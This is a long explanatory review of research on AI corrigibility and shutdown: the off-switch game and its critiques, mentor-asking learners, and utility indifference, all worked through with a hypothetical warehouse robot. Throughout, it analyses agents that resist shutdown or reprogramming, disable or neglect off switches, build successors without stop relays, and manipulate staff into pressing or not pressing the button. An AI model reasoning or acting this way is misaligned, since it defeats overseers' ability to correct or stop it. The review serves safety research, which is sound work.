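Suppose the robot proposes to cross a 3 mm crack. Staff have crossed a 2.9 mm crack and driven round a 3.05 mm one. The 3.05 mm crack is closer in size, but driving round it is no evidence that crossing is safe, so the relevant distance is the 0.1 mm difference from the crack they crossed. The robot crosses if its threshold is 0.2 mm and asks for help if its threshold is 0.05 mm.

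The agent also asks the mentor for help in a small, random share of rounds to keep training the learner. If the state is familiar in one of these rounds, the agent takes its own proposed action regardless of the mentor's answer, which it uses only for learning.

The designer sets ε to T^(−1/(n+1)), where n is the number of features that describe a state. With one feature and 10,000 rounds, ε is 0.01. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner proposes a wrong action about 10 times. Each mistake adds at most L × 0.01 to the risk, because the agent acts alone only by copying something the mentor did in a nearby state. For L = 1, the total extra risk is at most about 0.1. Over 100 million rounds, the learner makes about 100 mistakes, but each adds at most 0.0001, so the total falls to at most about 0.01.

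The share of rounds in which the agent asks also goes to zero, though very slowly if states have many features. The table omits constants.

| Features | Share of rounds with a question, T = 10,000 | Share of rounds with a question, T = 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 32% | 10% |
| 10 | 66% | 43% |

The average reward lost per round shrinks at the same rate, apart from a logarithmic factor. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of questions.

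The bound on catastrophe also leads to a bound on reward because the agent never sees its payoffs. It behaves the same way whatever they are, so the bound holds for every payoff function that fits the assumptions. One such function is the probability that the next state lies in a particular set, such as the north bay. The robot must therefore be in the north bay, or anywhere else, about as often as the mentor would have been at that point. Since it also takes nearly the same actions, it earns nearly the same reward.

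### A mentor who obeys

Neither paper discusses shutdown or modification, though the 2026 paper lists loss of control among the risks that motivate it. The calculations below apply the papers' definitions to the warehouse robot and are not published results.

Measuring regret against an obedient mentor does not by itself make the agent obedient. Suppose staff ask a robot to stop after 1,000 of 10,000 rounds. A mentor in the robot's place would comply and end with a total reward of 800. A robot that ignored the request would end with 8,000, so its regret would be −7,200. A limit on regret restricts only how far the robot's reward falls short of the mentor's, so this robot would satisfy any such limit.

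The theorem still rules this robot out, because the same behaviour has to satisfy the bound for every reward function at once. One such function gives a reward of 1 for each round spent switched off. Under it, the mentor scores 9,000 and the disobedient robot scores 0, but the bound allows a shortfall of only about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. To satisfy the bound, the robot must therefore be off for nearly as many rounds as an obedient mentor would be.

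The familiarity check gives a stricter result. Suppose a request has arrived and the mentor would comply. If the robot kept working without asking, it would be copying what the mentor did in a state no more than ε away. But working and complying lead to completely different next states, and under local generalisation that is possible only if the two starting states are at least 1/L apart. So if ε is below 1/L, the robot either complies by itself or asks the mentor, who complies. This holds however long the robot has been running.

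The robot also never disconnects its switch if staff never do, because it has no stored example of that action to copy. There is little risk that it will build a wall of pallets that blocks the stop signal, because it doesn't plan for reward and so gains nothing from the wall. Building one would also require it to depart from the mentor's behaviour many times.

This depends on what the mentor would do. If the mentor would ignore a stop request from a visitor, so will the robot. If the mentor cares only about moving boxes and would disconnect the switch, the robot will learn to do that too, and this will still meet the theorem's standard of success.

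Kosoy's method needs finite lists of states and hypotheses. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, but they need a known policy class and an exact measure of similarity. Their mentor only has to follow a fixed policy that satisfies the learning assumptions, and does not have to be sane in Kosoy's sense. However, their agent picks up the mentor's bad habits. If staff are idle most of the time, Kosoy's robot can still learn to work efficiently, but Plaut and colleagues' robot learns to be idle too. The same copying makes it obedient, because it does what the mentor would do even when another action would earn more.

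### A stop request unlike any before

Suppose every stop request so far has been a red light on the robot's panel. One night, during a power cut, a firefighter stands in the aisle and waves a torch to stop the robot. If the similarity measure reflects how unusual this is, no stored example is close enough, whatever action the learner proposes, so the robot asks the employee acting as mentor, who decides. Kosoy's confident agent would not ask, whereas an unfamiliar state still triggers a question from the agent of Plaut and colleagues, even if it has asked nothing for years.

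The weak point is the similarity measure. To the robot's camera, the scene might differ from an ordinary night shift by only a small moving light. If the distance is 0.005 and the robot has often kept working on night shifts, a threshold of 0.01 makes the state count as familiar, and the robot may keep driving without asking. Local generalisation can hold here only if L is at least 200, because such a small difference decides whether the robot should be off or running. To be sure of asking, the robot needs a threshold below 0.005. The designer's formula gives such a threshold for horizons above 40,000 rounds with one feature, or about 2 × 10²⁵ rounds with ten.

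Experiments suggest this problem is real. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes joint experiments with colleagues on CoinRun, a video game where an agent has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let agents hand over control to a mentor when a detector flagged something unusual. Several sophisticated detectors did no better than asking for help at random at the start of a level. Plaut suggests that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than such detectors usually face. A torch in a dark aisle may be just as hard to detect.

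The mentor also has to answer in time, and the theorems assume that the answer arrives within the same round. For slower mentors, Plaut suggests that the agent do nothing or follow a safe fallback policy until help arrives. Doing nothing would be safe for the firefighter unless the robot was blocking the exit.

### When the mentor's wishes change

The theorem assumes the mentor's policy is fixed from the start, but a fixed policy can include a response to new instructions. Suppose a sign on the wall reads "boxes" and staff replace it with one that reads "aisles". If the similarity measure gives the sign enough weight, the robot treats its new states as unfamiliar, asks the mentor what to do and learns to clear aisles. The guarantee still applies because moving boxes under one sign and clearing aisles under the other is a single policy.

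If staff change their minds and nothing visible changes, the guarantee no longer applies. The robot keeps moving boxes in familiar states and discovers the change only through its random questions. In one version of the algorithm, each wrong prediction divides a policy's weight by about 2.7. With one feature and a horizon of 10,000 rounds, the robot asks a random question about once every ten rounds. If staff switch to aisles after 500 rounds, the robot has already received about 50 answers supporting boxes. It needs about 50 answers supporting aisles, or another 500 rounds, before the two policies have equal weight. If staff switch after 5,000 rounds, it needs all of the remaining 5,000.

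This robot changes slowly, but it has no motive to resist change. It doesn't calculate what it would lose under a new goal, so it gains nothing by hiding its behaviour or avoiding the people who want to correct it. If technicians come to rewrite its program, it does what it predicts the mentor would do, or asks the mentor for help.

In a research agenda, Plaut considers the objection that asking for help assumes an agent that wants to cooperate. Plaut agrees that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking, and presents the approach as part of training an aligned agent, not as a way to detect a misaligned one. The agent should be uncertain about its true objective so that it has a reason to ask. Russell has the same idea in the off-switch game. Plaut offers the theorem as a concrete example, but the agent in the theorem has no such reason to ask. It asks because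 its program compares a distance with a threshold, and a reward-maximising agent with the same mentor might get more reward by skipping the comparison whenever it expected the mentor to say "stop".

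## The off-switch game: deferring because the goal is uncertain

An agent has its own reason to stop when asked if it wants what people want, is unsure what that is, and treats the request as evidence about it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this idea as a small game between a robot and a person who can switch it off. The game is an example of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a robot share one reward function but only the person knows it. More recent papers call these models assistance games.

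The robot has a plan, and it makes the first move. It can:

- **act**, carrying out the plan without letting the person intervene, for example by disabling the off switch;
- **switch itself off**;
- **wait**, which means announcing the plan and leaving the switch in working order. The person then either lets the plan go ahead or switches the robot off.

Let U be the value of the plan to the person, with 0 for the robot being off. The person knows U but cannot simply write it down for the robot, which has only a set of probabilities for it. Acting is therefore worth the expected value of U, written E[U], and switching off is worth 0. A faultless person allows the plan when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting yields whichever of U and 0 is larger. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two moves, is

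value of waiting = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative, because a robot that decides for itself has to make the same choice whether the plan is good or bad, while one that waits gets the right choice in each case. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the standard theorem in decision theory that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

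Suppose the warehouse robot plans to rearrange the north bay. The plan is worth +0.8 to the staff with probability p, and otherwise −0.8. (Kosoy's rewards never fall below 0, but a plan can leave people worse off than if the robot were off.) Acting is worth 0.8p − 0.8(1 − p), or 0.8(2p − 1). Waiting for faultless staff is worth 0.8p, because they stop the plan if it is bad. When p is at least 0.5, the difference is

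value of waiting = 0.8(1 − p)

At p = 0.6, acting is worth 0.16 and waiting is worth 0.48, so the robot gains 0.32 by waiting. At p = 0.99, the gain is only 0.008. At p = 1, it is 0, and the robot is indifferent between leaving the switch alone and disabling it.

### When the person makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it is supposed to do, and the toddler is a poor judge of whether it should stop, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible.

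Suppose warehouse staff make the wrong decision 5 per cent of the time, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × [0.95p − 0.05(1 − p)], which simplifies to 0.8(p − 0.05). Subtracting the value of acting leaves 0.8(0.95 − p). The robot therefore stops waiting once p exceeds 0.95, because it is then more likely than the staff to be right.

The table shows the gain from waiting rather than acting. The last column also charges 0.01 for the time it takes to ask.

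| Probability that the plan is good | Faultless staff | Staff who err 5% of the time | The same staff, with a cost of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 0.95 | 0.04 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.008 | −0.032 | −0.042 |

The same threshold determines whether the robot obeys a stop request that has already arrived. If p was 0.6, the request lowers it to about 0.07. Carrying on is then worth about −0.68, so the robot is better off stopping. If p was 0.99, the request lowers it only to about 0.84, because the robot thinks the staff have probably made a mistake. Carrying on is still worth about 0.54, so the robot ignores the request.

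*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the calculation to any set of beliefs, and to people whose error rate depends on whether the plan is good or bad. The second extension matters because waiting and acting lead to different results only when the person presses the switch. If the person approves a bad plan by mistake, the robot is no worse off than if it had gone ahead without asking. If staff let through a fifth of all bad plans but never stopped a good one, the robot would go on waiting at any p below 1. If they caught every bad plan but stopped 5 per cent of the good ones, it would stop waiting once p reached about 0.952. So a confident robot has a motive to disable the switch only if staff sometimes use it when they shouldn't, which cautious staff are likely to do.

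Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a different model of error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the value of waiting is

σ² × (average responsiveness of the person's decision to U) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrules the robot)

Responsiveness here means how much the chance of approval rises as the plan gets better. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it at random. Waiting is better only if the first term is larger, which requires the robot to be unsure enough and the person to be discerning enough.

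Keeping the robot permanently unsure of its goal might make it more obedient, but it would also make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss of usefulness grew with the number of actions it had to choose from.

### What the robot is unsure about

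Kosoy's delegating robot also starts out uncertain and lets a person make decisions, but it is uncertain about which actions are irreversible and never doubts that moving boxes is worth doing. It therefore counts permanent shutdown as a loss from the start.

In the off-switch game, the robot doesn't know what people want, and it learns about this from their decision to shut it down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that this works only if the robot sees a link between the decision and the value of its plan. In the earlier calculations, staff switch the robot off in 1 per cent of rounds whatever it is doing. Those shutdowns give it no information, so it gains nothing by leaving the switch connected.

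Both robots need people less as they learn. In the off-switch game, each decision by staff who are right 95 per cent of the time changes the odds by a factor of 19, if their mistakes are independent. A robot that starts at p = 0.5 reaches 0.95 after they approve the plan once and 0.997 after they approve it twice. If they then tell it to stop, it is still 95 per cent sure that the plan is good. Two approvals are therefore enough to remove its incentive to obey, though it had one at the start and the delegating robot never did.

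### Errors in the robot's idea of the goal

The argument so far assumes that the robot is uncertain in a way that lets evidence move its beliefs towards the truth. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when programmers make a mistake in the reward function or in the robot's initial probabilities.

In Carey's main example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 to the person or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ represents what the person cares about and is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The person knows θ and tells the robot which action to take. But there is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign, so that the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ.

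A robot with this error prefers the risky action whatever θ is, since it expects either 2 or 54. The more clearly the person shows that θ is 1, the more attractive the disastrous action becomes to the robot. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5 per cent of cases, and a loss of 50 in those cases lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. The person can never gain more than 2, so they would do better not to use the robot. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no reason to follow it.

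Carey then supposed that the programmers write separate code that makes the robot shut down whenever it receives the shutdown instruction. Now the person can order the safe action first. A sound robot obeys, and the person gets 1. A faulty robot takes the risky path, and the person shuts it down before it does harm. The expected value rises to 0.9. This repair fails if the robot can find a route on which the instruction never reaches it. The faulty robot takes that route because it allows for a small chance that the person will order a shutdown by mistake. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down also fails, because even a sound robot then shuts down instead of working.

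The theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues holds, but it doesn't apply to these cases because it requires the robot to have correct beliefs about θ. Carey argues that an off switch is for when every other safeguard has failed, so it should not depend on whether the designers got the goal and the initial probabilities right. It would be better if it depended only on one small module that they could check thoroughly.

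Even without a programming error, uncertainty about the goal may not lead an agent to defer. Neth (2025) gives two possible reasons in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*: the agent might not value learning, or it might value learning but not be certain to learn people's actual preferences by deferring to them.

### Fully updated deference

In the game, the robot learns about the plan only by waiting for the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this as an important limitation. If the robot could learn about the plan in other ways, it might disable the switch, find out what it needed, and then decide for itself.

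Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI made this the centre of an objection called the problem of fully updated deference. An AI that is unsure of its goal may think that people know the goal better, so letting them shut it down is better than guessing. But it could also avoid shutdown, learn what people know by observing them, and then pursue the goal on its own.

Suppose the warehouse robot thinks the staff want boxes moved, aisles cleared or stock counted, each with probability one third. Doing the right job is worth 0.8 and doing a wrong one is worth nothing. If staff switch the robot off, they will do the right job by hand, which is worth 0.5. A guess is worth about 0.27, so the robot prefers shutdown to guessing. But if it stays on and watches the staff for a day, it will learn which job they want and can then do it, which is worth nearly 0.8. The robot can work this out in advance, so it resists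 shutdown while it is still unsure.

If the staff really do want one of the three jobs, the outcome is mostly fine for them. Yudkowsky worries that all three hypotheses could be wrong. The staff might be reaching for the switch because the noise is damaging their hearing, which none of the robot's hypotheses includes. The robot would then learn all it can, settle on the least bad of the three wrong hypotheses, and have no further reason to defer to the staff.

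Yudkowsky argues that stopping the robot from learning so much would also remove its reason to defer. The robot has grounds to think people will pursue their goal better than it would only if their behaviour reveals that goal, and in that case it can learn the goal by watching them. Once it expects no more useful evidence, it averages over its remaining uncertainty and behaves like an agent with a fixed goal.

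Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, answered in an exchange that the blog Astral Codex Ten published as *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He said that staying on to observe is a plan that people might object to, for instance if the robot is blocking a railway line, so the robot should ask about that plan too unless it is certain what they will decide. Russell also thought that an AI would become certain of a very bad goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. He added that if the designers had excluded the true goal but included one so similar that pursuing it gave people 99.9 per cent of what they could have had, people would probably still do far better than they could alone.

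Russell is in effect saying that a well-informed agent has less need of an off switch. The warehouse numbers support this as long as the robot's confidence is justified. If 10,000 robots are each 99 per cent sure of their plans, 9,900 of the plans are good and 100 are bad. Staff who err 5 per cent of the time tell 495 robots with good plans and 95 with bad plans to stop. If all 590 refuse, the staff are better off overall.

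But suppose the robots are overconfident, and 2,000 of the plans are bad. The staff then try to stop 1,900 bad plans and 400 good ones, and the robots refuse every time because they still put their chance of being right at 99 per cent. They can't infer a fault from the number of requests unless their designers included that possibility among the hypotheses.

Yudkowsky expects this kind of error to be normal. In the exchange, he said that any learning rule people currently know how to state would settle on a goal far from human values, and that a perfect rule would produce an AI that did what people wanted but still would not let anyone shut it down. The blog post concludes that Russell and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody could correct. Carey's sign error shows that this can happen in principle, but neither Russell nor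 Yudkowsky offered evidence about how often it would happen in a carefully built system.

### Repeated rounds, long plans and costly questions

Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, kept the robot's goal correct and changed three of the game's other assumptions: that it lasts one round, that the person is rational, and that asking the person carries no penalty. After each change, the robot sometimes would not shut down, though they could often fix this with another small change.

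In their repeated version, the robot and the person play up to 100 rounds, and the robot has two possible actions. Suppose it proposes the first and the person tells it to shut down. In a single-round game it would comply, since it has learned that the action is harmful and has no chance to try the second. With 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on, do nothing that round, and propose the second action in the next. If the warehouse robot thinks its second plan has an even chance of being worth 0.8 per round, staying on is worth about 40 in total, compared with 0 for shutting down.

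Freedman and Gleave's fix is to give the person a "wait" button as well as an off switch. A rational person who rejects the robot's first action but would like its second presses "wait". If they press "off" instead, the robot can infer that none of its other ideas is worth trying either, so it no longer gains by staying on. The fix depends on the person using the buttons this way. If they panic and press "off" while the robot still has good plans to offer, they are making a mistake from the robot's point of view, and it has a reason to overrule them.

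People are also more likely to make mistakes in longer games, because the robot may ask them to approve a plan with many steps that depend on what happens along the way. Staff who judge a single trip correctly 95 per cent of the time might manage only 70 per cent for a month's schedule. The robot would then stop waiting for their verdict once it was more than 70 per cent sure. To avoid this, Freedman and Gleave suggest that the robot ask about one small step at a time. A commenter objected that small steps are not always easy to judge, since a person asked to approve the individual bits that a computer sends over the internet would not know what they were approving.

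Asking about every step also takes up people's time. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that checks whether to shut off before it picks up each mug. If that time counts against asking, the best policy is to skip some questions, so the robot sometimes acts on an uncertain plan without giving anyone the chance to stop it. The robot may still shut down when told to, and Freedman and Gleave are unsure whether to call that corrigible.

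In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a robot that receives a list of a person's choices and estimates the person's preferences from them before deciding whether to defer. If asking reduces the payoff at all, a robot with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person. Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 slightly unreliable choices. Robots that kept track of their uncertainty deferred in some of the simulations, while robots that used only their single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, never did. So a robot can lose its reason to defer because of how its designers represent its beliefs, long before it has learned enough to justify such confidence.

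Freedman and Gleave are somewhat reassured that most of their robots, when they fail, pause or ask for more information and are unlikely to carry out the plan that the person has just rejected. The robot that waits for its next turn behaves this way, but the warehouse robot at p = 0.99 attributes the request to human error and continues with the plan.

### When the robot knows things the person does not

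In the original game, the person knows everything relevant about the plan. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) let each side see only part of the situation. They found that a robot may then act without deferring to the person, even if the person is perfectly rational.

In their example, an AI assistant writes code to delete files from someone's computer. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the user knows which. The code is of a legacy or a modern type, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

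| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user cannot tell which type of code it has written. A user with version 1.0 faces an even chance of +3 or −5 and refuses, while a user with version 2.0 agrees, so the average payoff is 1. The assistant does better to run legacy code without asking and to ask only about modern code. This risks a loss of 1 but avoids missing a gain of 3, and the average rises to 1.75. The user can also now infer from being asked that the code is modern.

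More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, it can safely decide alone. An assistant can therefore always defer if it knows nothing the user doesn't, as in the original game, and never needs to if it knows everything the user knows. The warehouse robot shows how this applies to a confident agent. The staff's advantage over the robot is that they know what they want. Once the robot has learned that and can also see every aisle through its cameras, it has nothing to gain by consulting them.

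Giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, when the user knows only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always asks before running code. When the user knows the full number, the assistant asks about one type of code and runs the other without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to about 1.33, so the user benefits by the measure used in the game, but has fewer chances to press the switch. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can also make the assistant defer less. If the assistant can pass on everything it has seen, however, one of the best arrangements is for it to always defer.

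Garber and colleagues argue that a payoff function may leave out part of what people care about, so an assistant that raises the user's payoff by not asking may be avoiding shutdown for the sake of an incomplete goal. This is their answer to the objection that such an assistant is doing its job. Their results assume a single round, no penalty for asking and a rational user, and they don't know how often such examples arise in practice. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses the same game but ranks deference above the reward for the task.

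### A new instruction as more evidence

In these models, the robot's goal is to serve whatever the staff want, and it treats their instructions as evidence of what they want. If they tell an unsure robot to clear aisles instead of moving boxes, it may change jobs at once, without anyone having to rewrite its goal. But it can also discount their instructions. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell that, when people are not perfectly rational, a robot can serve them better by acting on the preferences it infers than by following their literal instructions, so a robot built on this principle will sometimes deliberately ignore an order.

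The models usually treat those preferences as fixed. A robot that has learned the old preferences may therefore mistake a real change of mind for an error, much like the agent in delegative inverse reinforcement learning.

Rewriting the robot's program differs from giving it an order, but the off-switch formula can be adapted to cover it. Let U be the benefit to the staff if the robot keeps its present program instead of accepting the new one, again either +0.8 or −0.8. The robot lets the staff decide as long as they are more likely than it is to be right. Judging a new reward function is probably much harder than judging whether a robot should stop. If staff misjudge the new program 30 per cent of the time, the robot blocks the rewrite once it is more than 70 per cent sure that its present program is better. It would still let the same people switch it off until it was 95 per cent sure of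 its plan.

The robot may well be that sure, because serving the staff looks to it like a better goal than almost any replacement. Suppose the staff want to give it a fixed goal of clearing aisles, and it is 90 per cent sure that they want clear aisles. It expects to be worth 0.72 to them with the fixed goal and nearly 0.8 with its present one, because its present goal lets it clear the aisles now and go back to boxes if it has misunderstood. It therefore has a reason to refuse the rewrite, even though it would do the job they asked for.

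The case for a rewrite is strongest when the fault lies in how the robot interprets people. If its program counts silence as approval, and the staff have given up complaining because it never helped, the robot concludes that they are content. When technicians arrive to correct the rule, the robot judges the correction by that same rule and expects the corrected version to serve the staff worse. In the 2022 exchange, Yudkowsky likewise argued that any AI that learns its goal by a rule of this kind would not let people edit the rule once it was running.

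## Utility indifference: compensating the agent for shutdown

In the off-switch game, the robot stops when asked because the request is evidence about its plan, and it loses that reason once it is sure the plan is good. Utility indifference gives an agent a reason to accept shutdown that does not depend on its having more to learn. If people shut the agent down, its utility function adds back all the utility it would otherwise have lost.

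*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced the idea with a person who keeps a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the slightest hint that it is turning against people. A very intelligent AI could deal with this threat by taking control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong asked what would change if the AI were indifferent to the explosion.

### Five requirements for a shutdown button

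Soares and colleagues, a group that included Armstrong, turned the idea into a definite problem. Programmers have a normal utility function, Uₙ, which is a first attempt at describing what they want and may be wrong. They also have a shutdown utility function, Uₛ, which rewards the agent for shutting down. They need to combine the two so that the agent meets five requirements:

1. It shuts down if somebody presses the button.
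2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. It builds subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises Uₙ.

In their model the agent acts once, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. Its utility is

Uₙ, if nobody presses the button

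Uₛ + f(a), if somebody does

where a is the agent's first action and f(a) is the compensation term. A constant term would fail for the same reason as a fixed reward for the off state, so Soares and colleagues define it through the agent's own expectations:

f(a) = E[Uₙ | no press, a] − E[Uₛ | press, a]

The first part gives the agent the utility it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, which removes its incentive to prevent a press. The second part subtracts the utility it expects from Uₛ after a press, which removes its incentive to cause one.

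The term depends on the agent's first action but not its second. After a press, the agent can no longer change the term, so it chooses whatever scores best on Uₛ and shuts down. Before the press, its expected utility if somebody presses the button is

E[Uₛ | press, a] + f(a) = E[Uₙ | no press, a]

With compensation, each first action has the same expected utility whether or not someone presses the shutdown button. The probability of a press therefore doesn't affect the agent's choice, and it takes the first action with the highest E[Uₙ | no press, a]. It will not give up any normal utility to make a press more or less likely.

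### A robot that loses nothing by stopping

Suppose a lifetime of work is worth 0.8 to the warehouse robot under Uₙ. If staff press the button, Uₛ gives the robot 0 for switching off and −1 for continuing to run. The robot expects to switch off, so its compensation is 0.8 − 0 = 0.8. With compensation, switching off is worth 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 and continuing to run is worth −1 + 0.8 = −0.2, so the robot switches off.

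Before any press, the robot's expected utility is 0.8, whether the chance of a press is 1 per cent or 99 per cent. The robot therefore no longer gains by disconnecting the off switch. At a planning horizon of 1,000 rounds, leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 0.8, while spending ten rounds disconnecting it has an expected utility of about 0.79, because the robot gets no reward during those ten rounds.

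Unlike a constant reward, the term also adjusts to circumstances. It is smaller in the quiet warehouse than in the busy one, and it shrinks when the robot has to charge. Soares and colleagues point out that an initially indifferent agent might win the lottery, which would give it a new reason to avoid shutdown. Over a longer life, the agent therefore needs a separate bonus and penalty for every possible history of actions and observations.

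Compensation does not depend on the robot being uncertain. If a compensated robot is certain its plan is worth 0.8, it gets 0.8 for stopping, so its certainty gives it no reason to resist.

Utility indifference also doesn't require the agent to have the right goal. In Carey's example of the mistyped sign, a compensation term would give the faulty robot as much reward for shutting down as it wrongly expected to get by continuing. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues contrast this with agents that are cautious because they are still learning people's values. If such an agent became confident in a mistaken view of those values, its usual incentives to resist shutdown would return immediately.

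The compensated robot also stops when staff press the button by mistake or a falling box hits the button, even if the robot's plan was good.

### Neglecting the button

An agent that is indifferent to whether its shutdown button is pressed is also indifferent to whether the button works. Suppose the relay that lets the button cut power to the robot's motors is wearing out. If the robot repaired it, the lost work would lower its expected utility from 0.80 to 0.79, so it doesn't make the repair.

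The penalty for running after a press doesn't help, because the compensation cancels it. If the relay fails, the robot expects to get −1 from Uₛ after a press, so its compensation rises from 0.8 to 1.8 and its total is still 0.8. A penalty of a million would raise the compensation by a million. Soares and colleagues prove that this holds for any cost, however small, and any loss under Uₛ, however large.

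Their own example is a construction project where the agent writes the software for the heavy machinery. The agent could make the machines halt safely when somebody presses the button, but it won't if doing so is at all inconvenient. Similarly, the warehouse robot might load its program onto a second machine without fitting a stop relay, because that would take a few minutes. It doesn't prefer a successor that nobody can stop, but it will build one if that is slightly easier.

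This breaks the fourth requirement, and Soares and colleagues attribute the failure to the fifth. An agent that maximises Uₙ until somebody presses the button has no reason to devote resources to shutdown, since doing so would lower Uₙ. They also reject telling the agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour above all else, because it might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

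The robot also plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that staff will switch it off tonight. It can do small jobs worth 0.3 today, or begin a month-long rearrangement of the north bay that is worth 0.8 if it finishes and nothing if it doesn't. It begins the rearrangement, even though the expected value to the staff is only 0.008. If it is holding a pallet over an aisle, it will not give up even 0.01 of value to lower the pallet before the power goes off. It therefore fails Carey and Everitt's test of caution, though it passes their test of obedience when staff press a working button.

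### Managing the news

The agent calculates its expected utility conditional on nobody pressing the button, so it can raise that figure by making an unpressed button evidence of a good outcome. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. But it could build a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. An unpressed button would then mean that the coin landed heads, so the agent expects 10 from building the arm and builds it.

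The coin still lands tails half the time, but the agent behaves as if arranging a button press after bad news prevented the bad news. The same reasoning would lead it to take a gamble at terrible odds. If it cannot reach the button, it may commit itself to doing damage whenever it gets bad news, so that people press the button for it. For example, the warehouse robot might smash crates after every small delivery.

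The robot also has an incentive to stop people from pressing the button after good news. Suppose staff usually switch it off when it has moved so many boxes that the aisles are jammed. The robot counts moving that many boxes as a success, so it has a reason to talk them out of the habit. Although it has no incentive to change the overall chance of a press, it may still try to change the circumstances in which people press, which violates the second and third requirements.

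Taylor and colleagues asked for a way to combine two goals so that an agent has no incentive to cause or prevent the switch, has an incentive to keep the switch working, and has reasonable beliefs about how its actions affect the switch. They knew of no method that did all of this. Two later constructions each solve part of the problem.

### Causal indifference

Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might stop an agent from managing the news. The agent would consider what would happen if an outside intervention kept the button from being pressed, rather than what it would expect on learning that nobody had pressed it. Jessica Taylor's causal indifference works this way.

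The version in *two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* uses a hidden die. With a very small probability ε, an invisible mechanism stops the button from going down. With the same probability, another mechanism pushes it down automatically. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent sees whether the button is down but never sees the die, and its utility counts only the two rare cases. Apart from the factor ε, it maximises

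q × E[Uₙ | do(no press)] + (1 − q) × E[Uₛ | do(press)]

where q is a weight that the designer chooses. In both of the cases that count, physical force on the button has no effect, so the agent gains nothing by pressing or guarding it. The mechanical arm becomes pointless as well, because in the case where Uₙ counts, the arm cannot push the button down, and the coin still lands tails half the time.

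Since Uₛ now counts before any press, the robot may maintain its relay. With q = 0.5, repairing the relay is worth 0.5 × 0.79 + 0.5 × 0, or about 0.40, while leaving it to fail is worth 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 1, or −0.10. But if q is above about 0.99, the robot puts so little weight on Uₛ that it neglects the relay again.

One of the two remaining faults the post describes is that the agent acts as if the state of the button were unrelated to whether people push it, so anyone with ordinary beliefs can offer it bets that it will accept and usually lose.

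The other fault is more dangerous. The agent cares about the rare case in which people push the button and nothing happens. They would then try to stop it by other means (the post's example is bombs), so the agent has a reason to prevent this, for instance by manipulating them psychologically. The warehouse robot would leave the button alone but might guard the fuse box. Staff could promise not to touch the fuses if the button failed, but the post calls this kind of solution brittle and unrealistic.

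### Holtman's construction

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, kept the compensation term but changed when and how the agent calculates it. At the moment of the press, the agent compares two values, both starting from the situation it is now in:

f = (value of carrying on under the normal reward) − (value of acting under the new reward)

The agent no longer looks back to its previous action or supposes that nobody pressed the button. This matters when the agent is certain that a press is coming, because the 2015 formula then depends on what the agent would expect in a case that has probability 0, which is undefined, like division by zero. In Holtman's simulations, treating the undefined value as zero produced an agent that tried to delay the press.

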